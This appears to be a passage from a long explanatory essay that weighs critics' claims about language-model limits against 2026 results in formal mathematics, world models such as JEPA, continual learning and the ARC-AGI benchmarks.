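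The part of the finding that survives is that reasoning models from early 2025, without tools, couldn't reliably carry out a long, exact procedure, even when given the procedure and plenty of room to write. The evidence comes mostly from Apple's own runs, since the rerun on X and Lawsen's trials were small. It doesn't establish a "fundamental" barrier to reasoning, because people also lose their place in a list of a thousand moves, and the experiment had no human group for comparison.

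### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems are a better test of whether models only repeat stored answers, because there is no known answer to store. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced 68 problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of that August. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them for difficulty and importance. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

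Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Further attempts, with larger budgets and varied software, raised Astra's total to five at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, so luck doesn't explain that result.

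The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it for a human reader. According to Epoch AI, an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, regardless of source.

Many of those solutions came from a batch of more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased model solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems the company gave it, or about 9%. Only 127 of the solutions came with formal code, so about two thirds had no machine-checkable proof when published. OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for ten and didn't disclose which problems they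 had failed to solve.

A proof that passes Lean's checks still needs some human checking. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a mathematician has to confirm that this statement is the intended problem. The argument in the accompanying paper may also differ from the one in the code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution.

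Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted in November that OpenAI's model had put Yang–Mills theory on a sound mathematical footing. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. The physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The other half of the official problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

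The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The next day, the organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic researchers then cut the code from 17 million lines to 76,000, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version and found no errors.

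Alpöge released a second result that day, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. It also concerns Navier–Stokes, but it is less secure because the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when the Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that current AI couldn't have found it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge's letter, which Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports this. Alpöge writes that he chose the approach and a simpler problem to start from, and that then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

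Human guidance explains much less of OpenAI's October results. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a report in the science magazine Quanta, collected with other reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat stored answers. Critics can still say that the models recombine known methods. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov. But human mathematicians also build on earlier methods, and if "interpolation" includes combining old techniques into a new proof, it is not much of a limitation.

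Marcus's claim about unreliability is harder to test with mathematics, because developers can generate many problems, check the answers and discard the failures. A system that solves 9% of hard open problems is very useful when Lean can pick out the correct proofs, but the same success rate would be nearly useless for legal advice if the client couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

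### The neurosymbolic remedy

Marcus's remedy is a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, search or program execution. The network finds patterns and generates options to try, and the symbolic part applies rules exactly.

A language model and a symbolic program can divide the work of solving the Tower of Hanoi. The model writes a function with variables for the number of discs and the three pegs, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The interpreter produces all 32,767 moves for 15 discs correctly because a computer program performs exactly the operations over variables that Marcus says networks lack. Lawsen offered this experiment as a reply to Apple, but it is also decent evidence for Marcus's remedy of combining networks with symbolic programs.

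Mathematicians use the proof checker Lean in a similar way. A model proposes a step, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Lean's "formalistic, hyper-literal" style of computation with a language model's statistical workings. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested because people see this combination of insight and precision as "the key to general intelligence".

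However, a formal checker isn't always necessary for discovery. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model wrote this proof, the 18-page one mentioned earlier, in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version came afterwards, so the checker apparently made other people more confident in the answer but didn't help find it.

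Other researchers reject neurosymbolic approaches as a remedy. Rich Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" favours general methods over hand-built knowledge, told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The article, which Scientific American republished, also quotes Yann LeCun calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

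Neurosymbolic hybrids can have large advantages on tasks that suit them. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a system by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the language-model system it was compared with. Marcus says the study "very much vindicates" the Apple paper. He also admits that the system was built for one purpose, and he would like a general system that can work out which symbolic parts a new problem needs.

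### Does Claude Code support Marcus?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, comes closer to that. A harness of conventional software lets a language model read and edit files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. In April 2026, after the harness's source code leaked, Marcus described a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points as "straight out of classical symbolic AI" in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

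In a post on X the following month, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

The line counts prove very little, because nearly all software, including web browsers and payroll systems, contains if-then statements, and their number doesn't show whether they do any of the reasoning. To support Marcus's stronger claim, the hand-written rules would have to handle some of the difficult parts of the task, such as locating a bug or designing the repair. In a coding agent, the model does most of this work, and the tools carry out its instructions.

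A better test would change one component at a time. Lawsen's trials come close to doing this for tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about 8 discs when it had to list the moves, but it could write a program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, leaving the execution to a computer.

Epoch's Erdős test varied the model instead. In the benchmark run, all five models used the same agent software, with a Lean checker, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Only Astra solved any problems, so the software can't explain the difference. The margin was only two problems, but luck is also an unlikely explanation, because Astra solved the same two again in every further attempt, across different budgets and agent setups.

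Neither experiment used Claude Code. Someone could directly test Marcus's explanation of its success by running a much older model in the Claude Code harness and giving the newest model little more than a command line. If he is right, the older model should do nearly as well in the harness as the newest one does, and the newest should do much worse without it.

Marcus's more modest claim, that neurosymbolic tools "have to be part of the solution" (Marcus, 2026), has held up well. He says in this later post that he has argued this for 30 years, which is consistent with his writing in 2018 that deep learning was one tool among many and that nobody needed to abandon it. Laboratories now rely on interpreters and proof checkers for work that a network does badly alone, which counts against the view that a larger network would make such tools unnecessary.

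But Sutton could also cite Claude Code in support of his view. He objects to knowledge that people build in by hand, and an interpreter contains no knowledge of the bug a programmer wants to fix. It runs whatever program the model writes, so a better model can do more with the same interpreter.

"Everything I have said since 2001" also includes the argument that neural networks lack operations over variables. A model that writes a correct Tower of Hanoi function for any number of discs has at least stated such an operation. It may have memorised that function from its training data, but memorisation is a much less plausible explanation for the Lean proofs, which state and use variables throughout, because the problems they solve were still open in August 2026.

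## Do language models need a model of the physical world and the ability to keep learning?

Two days after Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yann LeCun responded to Elon Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived by calling it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He pointed out that no car could yet drive itself everywhere and no robot came close to an eight-year-old. The proof doesn't contradict his position, because he had said in a keynote that February that language models are strong wherever language supports reasoning, and had named code, mathematics and law, as Hindustan Times reported in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

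LeCun thinks language models fall short because they lack a world model. Rich Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and others argue that the problem is how the models learn, and that they stop learning. These criticisms are separate, since a system could have an excellent world model but frozen parameters, or could keep learning indefinitely from text alone.

### A child's eyes against a text corpus

LeCun's best-known argument compares the number of bytes in a training corpus with the number that reach a small child's brain through the eyes. The figures he uses have changed over the years. The first version below comes from a LinkedIn post quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, and the second from Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The third comes from a video clip that, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, circulated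 on X in November 2026.

| Version | Child's visual input | Text corpus | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 years (32 million waking seconds) at 20 MB/s: 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes: 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 30 |
| 2024 | 4 years (16,000 waking hours) at 20 MB/s: 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes: 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 58 |
| Reported November 2026 | 4 years (16,000 waking hours) at 2 MB/s: 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 2–3 × 10¹³ tokens at 3 bytes: 6–9 × 10¹³ bytes | 1.3 to 1.9 |

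The child's lead over language models in quantity of data has nearly vanished. Developers now use more text, but the main reason is that LeCun cut his estimate for each optic nerve fibre from ten bytes a second to one, the rate he also gave Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. At three bytes a token, the 36 trillion tokens behind Qwen 3 come to 108 terabytes, and the child's four years of visual data come to 115. These figures no longer support the original claim that children see far more data than language models read, only the narrower claim that similar quantities of data produce very different abilities.

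Raw bytes are a poor measure of useful information, since a large file of random digits contains nothing to learn. Fridman objected in 2024 that language is already compressed, because people have selected what seemed worth telling about the world. Video is repetitive, since most of one frame is the same as the frame before. LeCun reasonably counts this repetition as an advantage, because a learner that trains by prediction needs regularities to find. What matters is how much a learner can find out from the data about the task it will face, and neither side has a figure for that. The amount would vary by task, since books contain much more about tax law than about how hard to grip a wet glass, while recordings of a kitchen would be of little use for learning tax law.

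Children born blind receive none of the visual bytes in the table, yet learn to speak, reason and handle objects. This suggests that the optic nerve's data rate is the wrong quantity to calculate. It doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that intelligence needs grounding in some environment, which he told Fridman might be a simulated one, because these children still have touch, hearing and movement.

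In the February keynote LeCun remarked that 10¹⁴ bytes is about half an hour of uploads to YouTube, so a laboratory could easily fix a shortage of bytes. Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2, a video model described below, on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the waking hours of a four-year-old, and it still lacks a four-year-old's abilities. LeCun accepts that the hard part is the method. In LeCun and Manyika (2026, *Learning Abstractions*), he recalls working on video prediction for ten years in the hope that it would teach a system how the world works, and being surprised that the same technique worked so much better on text.

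### Do errors compound?

LeCun's other argument, summarised in Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, is that language models produce one token at a time, so their errors accumulate exponentially. If each step has an independent chance e of a fatal error, n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, the chance of success is 37% for 100 steps, as already mentioned, and 0.7% for 500. Training can lower e but never to zero, so answers should eventually fail if they are long enough.

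The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on both assumptions. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten, and errs on 10% of the steps in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it gets 90% of 100-step answers right, because all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers. Real errors probably cluster somewhat like this, since a model that misreads a question will make errors throughout its answer.

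Errors also needn't be fatal. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Reasoning models do correct their own work, and a harness lets them test it. The shortened Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 76,000 lines. If each line carried a 1% chance of fatal error, the probability of finishing the proof would be less than 1 in 10^300.

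LeCun could reply that Lean rejected the bad steps. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that systems that generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". That is a fair distinction, but it limits his argument to models that write a single answer straight through with no way of checking it, and the laboratories have largely moved on from those.

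The exponential curve describes some real behaviour. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, looked at results from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He found that success fell with task length roughly as it would if an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute. Better models had a lower chance of failing, so their success followed the same curve but fell more slowly. The argument also still applies where nobody can undo a mistake. A robot can't restore a glass it has dropped the way a programming agent can restore yesterday's files.

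### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun's proposed alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is motivated by a difference between text and video. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no one can list every possible next video frame. If engineers train a network to output one frame and penalise it by the squared difference in each pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is an average of the possible frames, so a ball that might bounce left or right turns into two faint balls. The penalty also gives background detail, such as a carpet, as much weight as the ball. LeCun's example in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview is a camera panning round a room, where a network might predict a wall and a light but can't predict the texture of the carpet.

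JEPA avoids this by predicting a description of the missing part. For video, training goes like this:

1. An algorithm cuts a clip into small blocks and hides many of them.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for the complete clip.
3. A third network, the predictor, takes the vectors for the visible blocks and the positions of the hidden ones, and guesses the vectors that the second encoder produced for the hidden blocks.
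4. The loss is the distance between the guess and those vectors. The training algorithm adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it. At no stage does any network redraw the pixels.

Because the encoder learns too, it can leave the carpet's texture out of the vectors, which makes prediction easier. But it could also leave out everything and give every clip the same vector, which would make prediction trivial and the loss zero. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA guards against it by setting the second encoder's weights to a running average of the first's, rather than updating them directly from the loss. *LeWorldModel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues including LeCun (2026), uses a simpler safeguard, a penalty that forces the vectors to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

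LeCun and Manyika compare JEPA's approach with the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without tracking the position of every molecule. The comparison is slightly too favourable to JEPA. Physicists chose those variables to answer a particular question, whereas JEPA's training loss favours whatever is predictable. JEPA could easily leave out a hairline crack in a ladder because it is hard to predict, even though it matters to someone about to climb the ladder.

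To turn this observation-only system into a world model in LeCun's sense, engineers add actions, so that the predictor takes the state at time t and a possible action and gives the state at t + 1. The system can then plan by trying sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one that ends nearest to the goal.

### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tested this on real robot arms. They first trained the encoder on over a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. They installed the finished system on arms in two laboratories where none of the training data had been collected.

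The robot received its goal as a photograph. It sampled many short sequences of movements, predicted the vector each would lead to, and repeatedly refined those whose predicted vectors were closest to the photograph's. Then it made the first movement, took a new picture and planned again. The table shows success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each. Octo is an earlier robot policy that learned by imitating human operators.

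| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

That result is impressive given that the system had 62 hours of robot data and was working in rooms it had never seen. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, so not generating pixels saved a lot of computation.

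The system is still far from being able to clear a dinner table. For pick-and-place, people had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand until one worked. Octo was a fairly weak baseline by then, and 20 attempts leave a wide margin of error. The experiment shows that a JEPA can plan simple movements from little robot data, but it doesn't rule out other designs doing the same.

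LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which aims to build a "universal world model" as the basis for general intelligence. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, before it had shipped any commercial code, according to Financial Express. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun gave no date for a first model. The funding reflects investors' hopes, while the experimental case for JEPA rests mainly on work from Meta and universities. This work includes *LeWorldModel*, whose network has about 15 million parameters, trains on a single GPU and plans simple tasks in simulation.

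### What do language and video models learn about the world?

LeCun could be right that world models are valuable but wrong that predicting words or pixels fails to produce them. The clearest evidence against him comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity with an error rate below 2%. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the new position, which showed that it used its representation of the board to make predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in seven language models.

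A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, though. No written description determines a kitchen.

A model can also predict well without learning the underlying structure. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's law, but the forces it gave followed a nonsensical formula that differed for each sample of solar systems. It had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for the orbits it was given. The network was small and trained for one purpose, so the result doesn't establish what a frontier model knows, but it shows that low prediction error is weak evidence of a world model, and this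 applies to JEPA too.

Some researchers test video models with a method from infant psychology. They show a model two clips, one of which is physically impossible because, say, an object disappears behind a screen, and check which clip gives the larger prediction error. *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), by Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, reports that V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one standard test, while a pixel-predicting model and language models with vision stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. LeCun is a co-author, and this is about the best evidence he has. But V-JEPA scored under 70% on two other tests, and later that year Bordes, Garrido and colleagues built *IntPhys 2*, a harder set with more realistic scenes. People found it easy, but the models tested, including V-JEPA 2, did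 little better than chance.

Video generators have had mixed results too. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed real events such as collisions and spilling liquids, and had models continue the footage. The best model got less than 30% of the maximum score. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic-looking videos but scored worst. Later in 2025, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google tested Veo 3 on visual puzzles in *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%.

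By November 2026, General Intuition had shown MIRA, a world model trained on 10,000 hours of the video game Rocket League. According to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, it simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' keys. It thus generates images predicting what follows from the players' actions, which LeCun told Fridman in 2024 generative models would not achieve. The description is the company's own, and a game is far more predictable than a street.

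LeCun's advice in February 2026 that "generative approaches should be abandoned for real-world understanding" is stronger than the evidence supports. JEPA has done better than generative models on simple tests of intuitive physics and plans faster, but every approach did badly on the hardest tests, and generative models have been improving. He also said in the keynote that agents cannot exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that language models can't do this. But coding agents exist, and repairing a program requires some idea of what the repair will do. His claim is more plausible for robots.

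### Sutton: imitation has no goal

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton – Father of RL Thinks LLMs Are a Dead End* (2025), Rich Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say, which is different from learning what to do. His objection would apply even to a perfect video predictor.

Pretraining data show which token a person wrote next, but not whether writing it was a good idea. A network trained to imitate a bad chess player will learn to play bad moves, and its training loss will be low if it imitates them accurately. A network trained by reinforcement learning loses the game when it plays badly, and can learn from losing. Sutton takes intelligence to mean achieving goals, and holds that without a goal no action is better than another. He doesn't count predicting the next token as such a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

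The missing feedback matters to him just as much. An animal expects something, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. If a chatbot tells someone to restart their router and they say it didn't help, the chatbot can suggest something else, but its parameters don't change.

One reply is that laboratories now give language models goals. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version of the model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to RL, without worked solutions from people to learn from. The training program rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a fixed format. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to reason at length, because long reasoning earned more reward.

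Researchers disagree about how much of that ability was new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds, which suggests that RL had mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. The answer may depend on how much RL a model gets, and the proofs of late 2026 fit the more optimistic view that RL can add new abilities.

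When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton answered that it is a special case. A system can compute the consequences of an axiom, but it has to act to learn the consequences of an action in the world. RL on checkable tasks therefore provides the goal Sutton asks for, but only part of the feedback from the world. Whether a program compiles is a real outcome, and so is whether the customer liked it, but the customer's reaction comes late and no checker can compute it.

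### Sutskever: models generalise worse than people

Ilya Sutskever helped make scaling the industry's main strategy, so his doubts carry some weight. He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever – We're Moving from the Age of Scaling to the Age of Research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His evidence was mostly the everyday puzzle that a model could score superbly on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

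Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first, because developers collect every contest problem they can find, make up more and train on them all. He also suspects that developers choose their RL tasks with the public tests in mind, which would raise scores without making the model much more useful.

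Judged by raw amounts of data, AI systems are far less sample-efficient than people. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text, set a limit of 100 million words because a child has heard about that many by the age of 13. Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as much text. In driving, a writer for the publication Transformer passed her test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation.

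Neither ratio is a clean measurement. Qwen 3 can answer questions about organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do, and Waymo's mileage includes the work its cars have done as well as the practice they needed. One reply to LeCun's November post, quoted by NDTV, was that a 17-year-old learner driver has had 17 years of training. Evolution presumably also contributed to the learner's abilities.

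Sutskever accepts that evolution might explain why people see and walk so well, since their ancestors did both for millions of years. But he argues that it can't have prepared anyone for algebra or programming, which people still learn from far fewer examples than models need. He infers that the human learning method is better, and that machines could have something like it. This is reasonable, but he declined to say in the interview what the method might be, so there is nothing yet to test.

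### Learning on the job

Patel's own worry is more practical. In the essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he says he spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for instance by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Their work was passable but did not improve, because he could not train them as he would train an employee. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has never touched the instrument and won't be able to play it however good the notes are.

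Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, makes the same complaint. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI Is Still a Decade Away* (2025), he says that you can't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. He compares a model's parameters to a hazy recollection of its training data, and its context window (the text it can take in at once) to working memory. He says people seem to move the day's experience from working memory into long-term memory, perhaps in their sleep, and models have no equivalent.

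The crude solution, to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, tends to damage what it knew before, because a network stores everything in the same parameters. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. After they taught a model new facts by ordinary further training, its score on a set of general questions fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. Their own method gives the model a large table of memory slots and updates only those that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. With this method, the model learned as many new facts, and its score fell by 11%.

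For many purposes, a model can learn well enough without changing its parameters. Google's *Gemini 1.5* (2024) describes giving the model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated from English about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Still, the model learned something useful from one reading, which few people could do.

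This sort of learning disappears when the session ends, unless the harness saves notes and loads them next time. Notes work well for facts, like which server to avoid or how a client spells her name. Patel doubts they can convey a skill. An editor who has worked with a writer for a year would struggle to write down everything she has learned about his taste, and her successor couldn't learn his taste by reading the list.

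*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, presents a method intended to move what a model learns from its context into its parameters. The method puts a demonstration of a task in the model's context, then trains the same model, without the demonstration, to match what it does with it. Because the model trains on its own answers rather than someone else's text, it forgets less. The team taught one model several skills in succession without it losing the earlier ones, but a year in a job involves learning hundreds or more.

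At least one commercial product also keeps learning. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes a model in Cursor's programming editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. The company uses programmers' decisions to accept or ignore these suggestions as rewards, and releases a newly trained version several times a day. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. The system has most of what Sutton asked for: a goal, real consequences and parameters that change in response. However, its task is narrow and feedback arrives within seconds. It also learns from all its users at once, whereas Patel wants a model that learns how one particular office works. A company that sold such a model would have to train, store and safety-test a separate version for every customer.

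## What can benchmark scores show about general intelligence?

François Chollet thinks most AI benchmarks measure skill at particular tasks rather than intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts, so its rating mostly reflects the chess knowledge and training its developers gave it and is very little evidence of its intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems end up playing a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less prior knowledge is more intelligent.

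Chollet also gives a formula. Without its weights and its averages over many tasks, it comes to this:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final task goes beyond that practice. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and one needed half as much knowledge and practice in total, that system counts as twice as intelligent. Nobody can calculate these quantities, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain things, and no general procedure can find those programs. A practical test has to approximate the formula by using puzzles that need only very common knowledge and giving every solver the same few examples.

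*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this covers everything people mean by the word. The definition also differs a lot from definitions based on economically valuable work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system could outdo an educated adult on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still score close to zero on Chollet's puzzles.

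### From coloured grids to games

Chollet runs his tests, the ARC-AGI series, through ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded. Each ARC-AGI-1 task has a few pairs of coloured grids, showing each grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule (say, "fill every closed shape with yellow") and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but uses harder rules, so that a program can't solve the tasks by trying enormous numbers of possible rules.

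ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The reference for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. To score an AI on a level, the test divides the reference player's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, argues that counting actions captures both how much a player had to explore and how many risks it took. Thinking between actions does not affect the score.

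ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was solved by some people, not that everyone solved all of them. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 75.7% | — | — |
| November 2025 | Best entry in the 2025 competition | — | 24% | — |
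| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | — | — | 0.37% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The 24% is not a fair starting point for ARC-AGI-2, because the competition entry that scored it spent only about $0.20 per task. A change of harness accounts for part of the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September.

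Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has unusually uneven scores: nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-1, good on ARC-AGI-2 and very poor on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a similar pattern in October (94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8%). Such gaps would be surprising if all three tests measured one general ability to learn. One explanation is that developers have had years to train models on grid puzzles, and the models have become good at those puzzles rather than at learning in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the worry that Chollet's whole approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

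### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games were the same, but the harnesses differed in how much they let Astra remember between moves.

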